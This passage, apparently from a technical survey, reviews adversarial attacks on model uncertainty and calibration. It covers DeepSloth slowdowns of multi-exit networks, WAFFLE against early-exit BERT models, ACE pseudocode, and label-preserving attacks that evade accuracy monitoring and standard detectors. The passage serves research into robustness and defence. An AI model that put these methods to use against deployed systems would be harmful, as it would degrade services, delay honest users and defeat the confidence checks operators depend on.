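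Ma and colleagues built a defence on this pattern. It raises the entropy of a suspicious image and then lowers it, and it makes a weaker correction when the entropy suggests a weak attack. An uncertainty adversarial example has high entropy by design, so this defence would treat it as a weak attack.

The fall in CLIP's entropy under attack fits the same pattern at a much smaller budget. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* used 100 steps each of PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) and AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. CW alone cut CLIP's average accuracy from 64% to 4%.

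The paper treats the lower entropy as an anomaly, because people often expect a model to become less certain as its inputs get harder. But the attack searches for images with a high loss, which are not hard in the usual sense, and a budget of 1/255 is enough to push them well past the decision boundary of a model this fragile. The way CLIP computes its logits probably contributes too. It divides the similarity between image and text, a number between −1 and 1, by a learned constant that can be as small as 0.01, at which point a change of 0.05 in similarity moves a logit by 5. A monitor that detects attacks by their high entropy would miss most of these errors.

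### DeepSloth

Hong and colleagues showed the clearest experimental separation between making a classifier unsure and making it wrong. They attacked multi-exit networks, which spend more computation when they are unsure. These networks have small extra classifiers, called exits, attached to their intermediate layers. If the output at an exit is confident enough, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. This saves a lot of computation on easy images. One of the networks, based on the VGG-16 architecture, classified 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at the first of its 14 exits.

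Their attack, DeepSloth, tries to make every exit unsure, so that the network has to run to the end. Its loss adds up the uniform cross-entropy over the exits:

$$L(x') = \sum_{i} \mathrm{CE}\bigl(u,\, p^{(i)}(x')\bigr)$$

where $p^{(i)}$ is the output distribution at exit i. Some multi-exit networks stop when confidence is high and others when entropy is low. A uniform output fails both tests, so one target works against either kind. The standard version of the attack takes 30 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Despite the plus sign in the printed update, the experiments must have used descent, because ascent would have made the exits more confident and the network faster.

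Early-exit efficacy measures the damage. It is the area under the curve that plots the fraction of test images that have exited against the fraction of the network's full computation used. Efficacy is close to 1 when most images exit very early and 0 when none exits before the end. The confidence thresholds at the exits affect both efficacy and accuracy. The results in the table are for thresholds at which the network loses at most 5% of its best accuracy.

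| Attack on VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Early-exit efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 89% |
| Misclassification, final output only | 0.79 | 29% |
| Misclassification, averaged over exits | 0.85 | 10% |
| DeepSloth, uniform target | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, target slightly favouring the true class | 0.02 | 81% |
| DeepSloth, target slightly favouring a wrong class | 0.01 | 4% |

Both misclassification attacks made the network less accurate and slightly faster. The effect was stronger on a network based on ResNet-56, where the averaged attack lowered accuracy from 87% to 1% and raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, so the network answered sooner. Plain DeepSloth lowered accuracy about as much as the averaged attack but removed nearly all the early exits.

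The last two rows test whether the slowdown requires errors. Hong and colleagues shifted the uniform target slightly, either towards the true class or towards a wrong one, and ran the attack for 75 smaller steps. Efficacy stayed near zero with both targets, but accuracy was 81% when the target favoured the true class and 4% when it favoured a wrong one. Once the outputs are nearly flat, a small difference decides which class ranks first, so the attacker can choose the label almost independently of the uncertainty. The choice depends on the intended victim, since a slowdown hurts whoever pays for the computation and errors hurt whoever uses the answers. With a cloud service, these may be different people.

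Efficacy is an indirect measure of uncertainty. An image continues past an exit whenever the confidence there is below the threshold, even if the prediction is far from uniform. The loss printed in the paper also omits the final output, which gives the answer when no early exit does. An efficacy of 0.01 shows that the early exits were unsure, but the final answer could still have been a confident mistake. The paper reports only efficacy and accuracy, not the entropy of the final output, which would be needed to check this.

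The pattern held for the other networks. On CIFAR-10, efficacy fell from 0.83 to 0.01 for MobileNet and from 0.89 to 0.06 for MSDNet, a network designed from the start to have exits. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, DeepSloth reduced the efficacy of all four networks to 0.06 or less.

Versions with other norms did less damage. On VGG-16, an attack bounded in the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary length of the perturbation, lowered efficacy to 0.22, with accuracy still at 60%. The paper suggests that these attacks are harder to optimise, but they were also limited to much smaller perturbations. The $\ell_2$ attack was limited to a length of 0.35, whereas changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives a length of 1.66.

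#### What a slowdown costs

Perturbing an image takes many forward and backward passes through the classifier, while the victim runs only one forward pass. An attacker who only wastes the victim's computation therefore uses more computation than the victim does. The attack makes more sense when uncertainty triggers something slower than computation, such as sending data over a network.

Hong and colleagues modelled this by splitting MSDNet between a small device and a cloud server. The device runs the network up to the first exit and sends the image to the server only if the prediction there has low confidence. A round trip to the server takes about 11 milliseconds. The device sent 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and 67% of clean Tiny ImageNet images, for an average of 7.4 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised these fractions to 96% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on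 Tiny ImageNet, and the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on both.

The abstract describes this as amplifying latency by 1.5 to 5 times. That fits the Tiny ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 the average delay grew about 22-fold. The range seems to come from dividing the added delay by the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, which gives ratios of about 1.8 and 5.

A newer attack called GateDrain can spread such delays to other users. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on response time. The target is again a device that refers uncertain images to a larger cloud model. The attack shrinks the margin between the top two classes until it falls below the referral threshold. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the share of images sent to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, without the attacker sending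 any extra requests. The cloud model's accuracy on the perturbed images fell only from 90.6% to 82.4%.

All users' requests wait in the same queue. In a simulated deployment already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users' requests grew about tenfold. Under other patterns of arriving requests, the increase ranged from 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold, so the harm depends heavily on the service's spare capacity. Counting only wrong labels would show an eight-point drop in accuracy but not the overloaded queue.

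#### Reusable and transferred perturbations

An attacker can use one perturbation for all images instead of computing a new one for each. Hong and colleagues computed such a universal perturbation from 250 training images in about two seconds. It lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62 and accuracy from 88% to 65%. On MSDNet, efficacy fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, while accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. Random noise of the same size lowered efficacy by at most about 3%.

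A universal perturbation meant to cause uncertainty mostly caused errors instead. It also pushed images towards a few classes. About 17% of the perturbed images were classified as "bird", although only 10% were birds. A likely reason is that flattening an output requires lowering its top class, which differs from image to image. Making a separate perturbation for each true class helped, lowering VGG-16's efficacy to 0.47 on average, but it also reduced accuracy further, to 35%.

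DeepSloth also had some effect on networks the attacker had not seen. Images made against MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63 and its accuracy to 78%. Images made against VGG-16 hardly changed MSDNet's efficacy, which was 0.87, but lowered its accuracy to 73%. An attacker who trained a substitute VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 still lowered the victim's efficacy to 0.63. Substitutes trained on parts of the victim's own training data lowered it to between 0.43 and 0.66.

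The most surprising transfer was to SkipNet, which has no exits and saves computation by skipping blocks in the middle of the network. Images made against MSDNet cut its computational savings from about 50% to 32% and its accuracy from about 94% to 37%. All of these effects are much weaker than those of the white-box attack, and some are mainly losses of accuracy. They are better evidence that an outsider can disturb such a system than that an outsider can control its uncertainty.

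#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training on ordinary PGD images teaches a network to keep the same label when its input is perturbed. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 this way and then attacked it with DeepSloth. Accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%, so the defence worked by the usual standard, but efficacy fell from 0.61 to 0.33. As in the linear example, the attack reduced the network's confidence while leaving its labels largely unchanged.

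The paper concludes that adversarial training is not a countermeasure, which is a little harsh given that the attack left the undefended network with an efficacy of 0.01. But even without an attack, adversarial training lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.61 and accuracy from 89% to 72%.

When the network was trained on DeepSloth images alone, its clean efficacy recovered to 0.74, and under DeepSloth it kept an efficacy of 0.44 and an accuracy of 67%. However, the averaged misclassification attack cut its accuracy to 14%, compared with 23% to 35% for the networks trained on different forms of PGD. Training on both kinds of image restored some resistance to misclassification but lost the gain in efficacy. In these experiments, networks that resisted one kind of attack were not fully resistant to the other.

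Adversarial training can make a classifier perform worse under attacks on its uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) attacked classifiers of handwritten digits with perturbations that target entropy. At every attack strength, the adversarially trained model had lower accuracy than the undefended one and gave less probability to the true labels. This conflicts with the DeepSloth results, where adversarial training kept accuracy at 70% while the undefended network fell to 13%. The datasets, models and attack losses all differ, so the general effect of adversarial training on uncertainty attacks remains unsettled.

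### The same contrast in text

Language models can also have early exits. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to them with an attack called WAFFLE. Since an attacker can't change a word by a small amount, WAFFLE replaces whole words with similar ones and keeps the replacements that bring the exits' predicted probabilities closest to uniform. It reuses the search procedure of TextFooler, an existing misclassification attack, which makes the two easy to compare.

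Two attacks on DeeBERT, a multi-exit language model, did about equal harm to its accuracy at spotting duplicate questions but had opposite effects on its speed. TextFooler lowered accuracy from 92% to 67% and raised efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40, making the model slightly faster. WAFFLE lowered accuracy to 69% but cut efficacy to 0.22, making the model much slower.

The observation that misclassification attacks don't slow a network down holds better for strong image attacks than for text attacks. On PastFuture, a model whose exits also use other exits' predictions, TextFooler alone cut efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 on one task. TextFooler stops once it has changed the label, so it may leave many texts close to the boundary, as DeepFool does with images.

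Some networks stop based on their predicted labels instead of their confidence. PABEE, another multi-exit language model, stops when several exits in a row agree. To delay this, an attacker in principle has to make successive exits disagree. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes an attack called SAME that adds this as a separate goal. WAFFLE doesn't include this goal, but it still cut PABEE's efficacy from 0.32 to 0.08 on a task about whether sentences are grammatical, probably because nearly flat outputs change their top class easily from one exit to the next. TextFooler lowered accuracy on the same task to 5%, compared with 48% for WAFFLE, but left efficacy at 0.23.

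These text results need some caution because the original label may no longer be correct for the altered sentence. In one example from the grammar task, replacing "He" with "Her" made a sentence pass all 11 early exits and changed the model's answer. Coalson and colleagues count this as a misclassification, but such a swap can easily make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Mismatched subjects and verbs were common among the successful attacks, so some of the model's uncertainty may have been reasonable.

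### Uncertainty as a route to errors

Some attacks with "uncertainty" in their names aim to cause misclassification and use uncertainty only as a means to that end. In *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) ran a network 50 times on each image, randomly switching off different neurons each time (Monte Carlo dropout). They measured uncertainty as the variance of the 50 outputs, averaged over the classes, and perturbed the image to increase it. The attack succeeded if the predicted label changed.

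This works because the two goals point in similar directions at first. For one image of a handwritten digit, the gradients of the loss and of the uncertainty agreed on the direction of change for 693 of 784 pixels. For another they agreed on 639. In the linear example the agreement is complete as long as the classifier is right. Two images are not much evidence, but the success rates also suggest a large overlap:

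| Attack, with several steps | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss | 82.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| Raise uncertainty until the label changes | 75.7% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Raise uncertainty, then lower it after the label changes | 65.1% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| Raise both loss and uncertainty | 85.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The second attack doesn't need the true label, because it only checks whether the prediction has changed. The third is meant to produce a confident error, so it switches to lowering the uncertainty once the image has crossed the boundary. It succeeded less often, which Tuna and colleagues attribute to the fact that the peak of this uncertainty measure can lie beyond the boundary. If the image has crossed the boundary but not yet reached the peak, lowering the uncertainty takes it back into the original class. An attacker who only wanted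 uncertainty would continue to the peak, whichever side of the boundary it was on.

In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) use uncertainty to decide where to change an image. They train a second network to pick out regions that leave the classifier unsure, then run an ordinary misclassification attack on those regions only. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the unrestricted attack changed 87% of the image values and the restricted one changed 55%, and both reduced accuracy from 92% to zero. On an adversarially trained classifier, restricting the attack lowered the share of changed values from 79% to 56% but weakened it slightly, leaving accuracy at 33% instead of 31%.

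For Dia and colleagues, the benefit is that the changes are harder to see. In their evaluation, they count a wrong answer as a full success even when the classifier is confident in it.

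## Lowering confidence while the predicted label stays the same

A fraudster may benefit from lowering the confidence of a bank's model even if the predicted label doesn't change. Dang and colleagues describe a fraudster who links an account to both honest and fraudulent users until the model's fraud score for it falls from 99% to 60%. The predicted label is still "fraud", but a bank that acts automatically only on high scores will leave the case to a human reviewer. This is an underconfidence attack with the added constraint that the perturbed input must keep the predicted label of the original.

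### What the constraint gains and costs

The main advantage of leaving the predicted labels unchanged is that the attack is harder to notice. Anyone who tracks a model's accuracy will notice an ordinary misclassification attack and may retrain or withdraw the model. If no label changes, accuracy stays the same, however badly the attack damages the confidence scores. The damage appears when someone uses those scores to decide which predictions to trust and finds that they no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

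The perturbation can also be smaller, because it doesn't have to move the input across the decision boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender can raise the model's confidence in its wrong predictions and lower it in its correct ones. This works better than pushing a likely defaulter just across the boundary, where the model would predict "will repay" with too little confidence for the lender to approve the applicant.

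In principle, an attacker can make the output nearly flat without changing the predicted label, because the top class needs only a tiny lead, as in the version of DeepSloth that slightly favoured the true class. In practice, a small change to the input swaps the top two classes more easily as the output gets flatter, so a search that must never swap them can get stuck well short of a uniform output.

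Keeping the predicted label fixed hides an attack from people who watch only the predicted labels, but an attack that lowered confidence on many inputs would immediately change the mean confidence or the rejection rate. Tracking either of these requires no true labels. Tracking accuracy does, and a lender may not have them for years.

### ACE

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, can be written in a few lines. In them, f is the model under attack and g is the model whose gradient the attacker uses.

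```
input: image x, true label y, victim f, gradient model g, step eps

k   = label that f predicts for x
eta = sign(gradient of g's confidence in k, with respect to x)

repeat up to 15 times:
    if k == y:  x_new = x - eps * eta     # f is right: lower confidence
    else:       x_new = x + eps * eta     # f is wrong: raise confidence
    if f still predicts k for x_new:
        return x_new
    eps = eps / 2
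return x                                  # no usable step found
```

The second line uses a gradient to find, for every colour value, the direction that raises confidence in the label the victim already predicts. ACE computes this gradient only once, whereas PGD recomputes it after every step. ACE then moves every colour value by the full step, to lower confidence if the victim is right and to raise it if the victim is wrong. If the predicted label changes, ACE goes back to the original image and tries a step half as long in the same direction. If all 15 attempts change the label, it returns the original image.

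The earlier linear classifier had a logit of 4 for the true class, and a budget of 10.2 colour levels was enough to change its label. With a starting step of 16 levels, ACE would change the label, halve the step to 8 and stop there, with a logit of 0.86 and a confidence of 0.70. If it shrank the step by a tenth each time, it would stop at about 9.4 levels, with a confidence of 0.57. Galil and El-Yaniv chose the halving arbitrarily and expect that decreasing the step more gradually, with more attempts, would work better.

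With white-box access, g is the victim model. In the black-box version, g is a set of ten ResNet50 networks that the attacker trained or downloaded, and the attacker queries the victim only for its predicted labels. Many services return labels without probabilities, so this requirement is easy to meet. Galil and El-Yaniv credit an earlier paper with a similar attack on one family of uncertainty models, but ACE works on any classifier for which the attacker has a usable gradient.

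### Risk and coverage

ACE is designed to disrupt the ranking of predictions by confidence, which ECE measures poorly. If an attack halved every confidence score, ECE would rise sharply, but the ranking would stay the same. A risk-coverage curve measures the ranking directly.

Suppose a system accepts a prediction only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate among them. With n inputs, and $g_i$ equal to 1 if the system accepts input i and 0 if it rejects it,

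$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i]}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Lowering the threshold from the highest confidence to the lowest traces the curve. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the selective risk is about 5% at full coverage but 0.5% at 80% coverage, so rejecting the least confident fifth of the images removes most of the errors. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better.

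Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the error rates among the one, two, three, four and five most confident predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.04. If it has the highest confidence, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC is 0.46.

Two reference points help in reading larger results. If confidence carried no information and the ranking were random, the expected AURC would equal the overall error rate e. If every wrong prediction ranked above every right one, the selective risk would be 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any larger coverage c, so the AURC would be

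$$\int_0^e 1\,dc + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e + e\log\frac{1}{e}$$

### ACE on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using softmax probability as the confidence score. The table gives the AURC as a percentage, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The "random" and "worst" columns come from the two formulas above and each network's accuracy, which the attack left unchanged.

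| Network | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 28.2 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
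| VGG16 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 61.7 |

With white-box access and a step of 0.005, ACE made the ranking of predictions by confidence close to the worst possible on every network. On EfficientNetB0, which gets about 22% of the images wrong, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong, so nearly all its mistakes had moved to the top of the ranking. Even the black-box attack at 0.05 made ranking by confidence worse than ranking at random on all five networks.

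The small black-box attack harmed ResNet50 much more than the other models. The attacker's gradient came from other ResNet50 networks trained on the same data, so this case is close to white-box. The other black-box columns are better evidence of what an outsider could do.

A step of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one colour level, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round the whole perturbation away. Even the step of 0.005 shrank, after the halvings, to an average of about half a level. These results therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers into the network. The black-box perturbations at 0.05 averaged five to seven levels and would survive rounding.

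A longer step isn't always more harmful. On VGG16, the black-box attack caused a higher selective risk at coverages above 0.6 with a step of 0.005 than with a step of 0.05. The gradient describes the network only near the original image, so a long step can reach a point where the gradient's direction no longer applies. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest taking several small steps, as PGD does.

They also tested ACE on an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0. The training reduced the attack's effect at a white-box step of 0.0005, where the AURC was 14.5%, against 29.2% for the ordinary network. It didn't help at 0.005, where the AURC was 57.0% against 55.3%. Their conclusion that the training gave no significant protection is therefore right only for the larger step.

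#### Ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

Averaging several networks helped against small steps but hardly at all against larger ones. At a white-box step of 0.0005, the AURC was 26.9% for one ResNet50, 17.7% for an ensemble of three and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At 0.005, these rose to 55.5%, 53.3% and 51.1%. In the black-box setting, at a step of 0.05, the AURC of an ensemble of five rose from 6.4% to 38.1% when the attacker used other ResNet50 networks, and to 29.1% when the attacker used different architectures. Ledda and colleagues had found ensembles the least robust of the methods they attacked, but their attacks had a different aim, to raise confidence on unfamiliar images.

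Monte Carlo dropout measures confidence by the entropy of the average output over many randomised runs. The black-box attack did slightly less damage with this score than with plain softmax. At a step of 0.05, MobileNetV2 reached 27.5% with dropout and 31.8% with softmax. Using 30 runs instead of 10 made no difference. A white-box attacker can target the entropy directly, or ignore the dropout and target the ordinary softmax probability. Galil and El-Yaniv recommend the second, simpler attack for larger steps. At a step of 0.005, the simpler attack did more damage in three of their four comparisons, but the direct attack was clearly stronger on VGG16 with 10 runs, at 52.1% against 40.8%.

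SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to accept at a chosen coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it on CIFAR-10, keeping coverage at its pre-attack level. With a VGG16 backbone, which accepts 77.8% of images, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked the selection output and to 8.29% when they attacked the softmax probability. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all test images. If it accepted all of those, the error rate on accepted images would be 6.46/0.778, or 8.30%, so the softmax attack got nearly all the misclassified images accepted. For a ResNet18 backbone, the same calculation gives a maximum of 7.98%, and the attack reached 7.96%.

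#### The need for true labels

ACE uses the true label only to decide whether to lower or raise confidence on an input, but much of the damage depends on that choice. An attacker without labels can still lower confidence on every input, but can't pick out the victim model's mistakes and push them to the top of the confidence ranking.

Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. This helps only on images that the other model gets right and the victim gets wrong. Classifiers trained on the same data probably share many of their mistakes. On a shared mistake, the attacker would lower the victim's confidence in a wrong answer, which improves the confidence ranking. The reported experiments all use true labels, so they don't measure how much damage the attack does when the attacker has to guess the labels.

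Some attackers don't need to know the correct labels. An attacker trying to ruin the lender, for example, could raise the classifier's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject", regardless of who would have repaid.

### Calibration attacks

Obadinma measures the damage by ECE instead of by ranking, and builds the attacks from many small trial changes instead of one step. For the underconfidence attack, the quantity to minimise is the margin

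$$M(x') = p_k(x') - \max_{j \neq k} p_j(x')$$

where k is the label the model predicted for the original image. A search procedure proposes a change to the image, and the attack keeps it only if M has fallen and k is still the predicted label. Without the second condition, M would turn negative once another class overtook k, and the search would continue towards a confident wrong answer. The attack stops when M drops below 0.01 or when it has used up its allowance of trials.

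The overconfidence attack minimises $1 - p_k$ with the same test. The maximum miscalibration attack uses ACE's rule, lowering confidence on correct predictions and raising it on wrong ones, so it also needs the true labels. The random confidence attack picks a random target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

#### Two search procedures

The black-box version uses Square Attack, a random search that recolours square patches of the image at random positions. It needs no gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities to compute M. ACE's black-box version requires less information from the model. Square Attack normally starts by perturbing the whole image, but Obadinma removed this step because it tended to change the label. The budget was 0.05, or about 13 colour levels, which is larger than the usual 8/255. The attack ran for up to 1,000 trials per image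 on 500 test images from each dataset.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the model's accuracy was 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 69 |

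The underconfidence attack halved mean confidence and raised the ECE tenfold, using an average of 74 queries per image (median 43). The overconfidence attack worked as intended but caused little miscalibration, because an accurate model can't be very overconfident on average. If a model is right 88% of the time, its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points.

Other models gave similar results. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.882 to 0.404 for a vision transformer and from 0.945 to 0.534 for Swin-Large, a newer transformer. On a set of German traffic signs, ResNet-50's mean confidence fell from 0.980 to 0.591. Larger models generally took more queries to attack but ended up about as badly miscalibrated as smaller ones. After the underconfidence attack, the ECE was 0.531 for ResNet-18 and 0.538 for ResNet-152.

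The white-box version uses PGD, with ten steps and the same budget. On CIFAR-100 it lowered ResNet-50's mean confidence only to 0.747 and raised the ECE only to 0.213, although an attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without. Much of this shortfall comes from the acceptance test. A full PGD step moves every colour value at once and often changes the label, so the attack has to discard it. To avoid this, Obadinma randomly dropped 95% of each update, which made the steps much weaker. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the PGD version did slightly more damage than Square Attack. A search that shortened a step whenever it changed the label, as ACE does, would probably do better on CIFAR-100 too, so these white-box figures are better read as a lower limit on what an attacker with gradients could achieve.

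#### Repairing the label instead of rejecting the change

Dang and colleagues' attack on graph networks may temporarily change the predicted label. When that happens, it switches to a loss that restores the original label and then goes back to lowering confidence. It also estimates in advance how much each change to a link would shrink the gap between the top two classes, and gives less weight to links likely to flip the label.

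In a comparison on 100 nodes, the complete method succeeded on all 100 and reduced confidence by 0.36. A simpler gradient attack using the margin loss succeeded on 76 and reduced confidence by 0.29. Changing links at random reduced it by 0.24, which means that much of the reduction didn't require optimisation. The switch to a label-restoring loss didn't clearly help by itself. On both CiteSeer and Cora, adding it raised the ECE for four of the nine calibration methods and lowered it for the other five.

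Some attacks lower a model's confidence without requiring its answer to stay the same. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered the confidence that language models state in words, and the models' answers often changed too.

### Is it easier to lower confidence or to raise it?

To compare raising and lowering confidence, Obadinma selected test images with a confidence within one percentage point of 80% or 90%, then counted the queries needed to move it ten points up or down. Lowering confidence always took fewer queries. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, lowering it from 90% took 8.5 queries and raising it took 36.5. From 80%, lowering it took 6.5 queries and raising it took 9.8.

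Part of this asymmetry comes from the probability scale. In the two-class example, the logit equals log(p/(1 − p)). It changes by 0.54 when confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and by 0.81 when confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90, which is 1.5 times as much. The query counts have the same ratio. Starting from 0.90, a fall to 0.80 changes the logit by 0.81. A full ten-point rise would require a confidence of exactly 1, but the attacked images reached 0.99 on average, which changes the logit by 2.40. That change is three times as large, and the attack took about four times as many queries. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry was much larger for the vision transformer, where the attack needed 20 queries to lower confidence from 90% and 884 to raise it.

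The comparison changes if the attack can also lower accuracy. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) found that ordinary PGD pushed confidence further above accuracy than an underconfidence attack could push it below. When PGD suppresses the true class, accuracy falls and confidence in another class rises, and both changes widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. An attacker who must keep the predicted label can't widen the gap this way, because accuracy stays the same.

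### Detection and transfer

Obadinma trained standard detectors on both attacked and clean images, then tested whether they could tell the two apart. LID uses the local geometry of the network's internal representations, another detector uses the Mahalanobis distance from those representations to the nearest class, and SpectralDefense detects unusual frequencies. The table gives each detector's area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-100, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

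| Detector | Ordinary Square Attack | Underconfidence, Square | Ordinary PGD | Underconfidence, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The underconfidence attack was harder to detect in every case, but the Mahalanobis detector still worked fairly well, reaching 0.95 against the PGD version on traffic signs. The overconfidence attack with Square Attack was better hidden, and SpectralDefense scored only 0.50 to 0.52 against it on all three datasets. One likely reason for the general drop in detection is that an image that keeps its label also stays closer to its own class inside the network. None of these detectors uses the most obvious clue, the fall in mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, which an operator could see on a chart without training anything.

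The attacks transferred to other models but had a weaker effect. Images made against the vision transformer with Square Attack lowered ResNet-50's mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.780, and images made with PGD lowered it to 0.729. Obadinma also averaged the outputs of the two networks to test an ensemble's robustness. The ensemble's mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with Square Attack and to 0.637 with PGD. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.028 to only 0.091 with Square Attack and 0.048 with PGD.

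The ensemble stayed roughly calibrated under PGD because its accuracy fell along with its confidence. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, because it adds up the gaps in the separate bins without letting them cancel. The ensemble's accuracy was therefore at least 0.892 before the attack and at most 0.685 (0.637 + 0.048) after it. The same reasoning puts its accuracy under the Square version at 0.80 or less. The attack checked the label only on the transformer, so the ensemble's label could change. ACE's black-box version borrows its gradient from other models but avoids this problem by checking every label on the victim itself.

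### How large can the ECE get?

Obadinma derives an upper limit on the ECE for a classifier with K classes and accuracy q. The highest of K probabilities can't be lower than 1/K or higher than 1. A correct prediction, which counts as 1 towards accuracy, can therefore differ from its confidence by at most 1 − 1/K. A wrong prediction, which counts as 0, can differ by at most 1. Averaging within a bin can only make these differences cancel, so

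$$\mathrm{ECE} \le q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q)\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

A perfect maximum miscalibration attack would reach this limit by putting all the correct predictions in one bin with a confidence of 1/K and all the wrong ones in another with a confidence of 1. An attack that only lowered confidence would lower the confidence of every prediction to 1/K, and Dang and colleagues give the resulting ECE as q − 1/K.

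For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with q = 0.881 and K = 100, the two limits are 0.991 and 0.871. The attacks reached 0.606 and 0.540.

The loss function explains the shortfall better than the limited number of iterations, which is Obadinma's explanation. In the paper's own test of longer runs, the ECE levelled off near 500 iterations and gained little up to 5,000. Minimising the margin leads to a tie between the top two classes, and the attack stops when the margin falls below 0.01, regardless of the probabilities of the other 98 classes. If every correct prediction ended in an exact two-way tie and every wrong one reached full confidence, the ECE would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119, or 0.56. The reported 0.606 is slightly higher, presumably because some probability also went to other classes.

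The mean confidence after the maximum miscalibration attack was 0.502, which is consistent with this. Even if every wrong prediction had a confidence of 1, the correct ones would have averaged at least 0.43, compared with 0.01 for a uniform output.

### A tie is not a uniform output

The underconfidence attack's mean confidence of 0.465 is just as far from 0.01. The entropy of a single output with that top probability, out of a maximum of 4.61 nats, depends on how the other 99 classes share the remaining 0.535. It is 0.90 nats if a second class also has 0.465 and a third has the rest, and 3.15 nats if all 99 share the 0.535 evenly. Obadinma doesn't report entropy, so the actual values could lie anywhere between these two.

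Dang and colleagues found the same limit on graphs, where the margin loss often flipped the label. Many of the failed attacks changed nothing, and most of these were on nodes with confidence around 0.55.

An attacker can get an input rejected by a system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 by making the top two classes tie. If the system instead rejects only outputs with entropy above 2 nats, the attacker has to spread probability over at least eight classes, but a two-way tie already minimizes the margin loss.

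## Attacks on Bayesian models and other measures of uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. To make a prediction, it averages the softmax outputs from many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. An ensemble averages the outputs of a few separately trained networks. An attacker can try to raise more than one kind of uncertainty in these models, and usually has to estimate the gradient from samples.

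### Average uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose S sampled networks give the output distributions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(S)}$, with average $\bar p$. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr) + I$$

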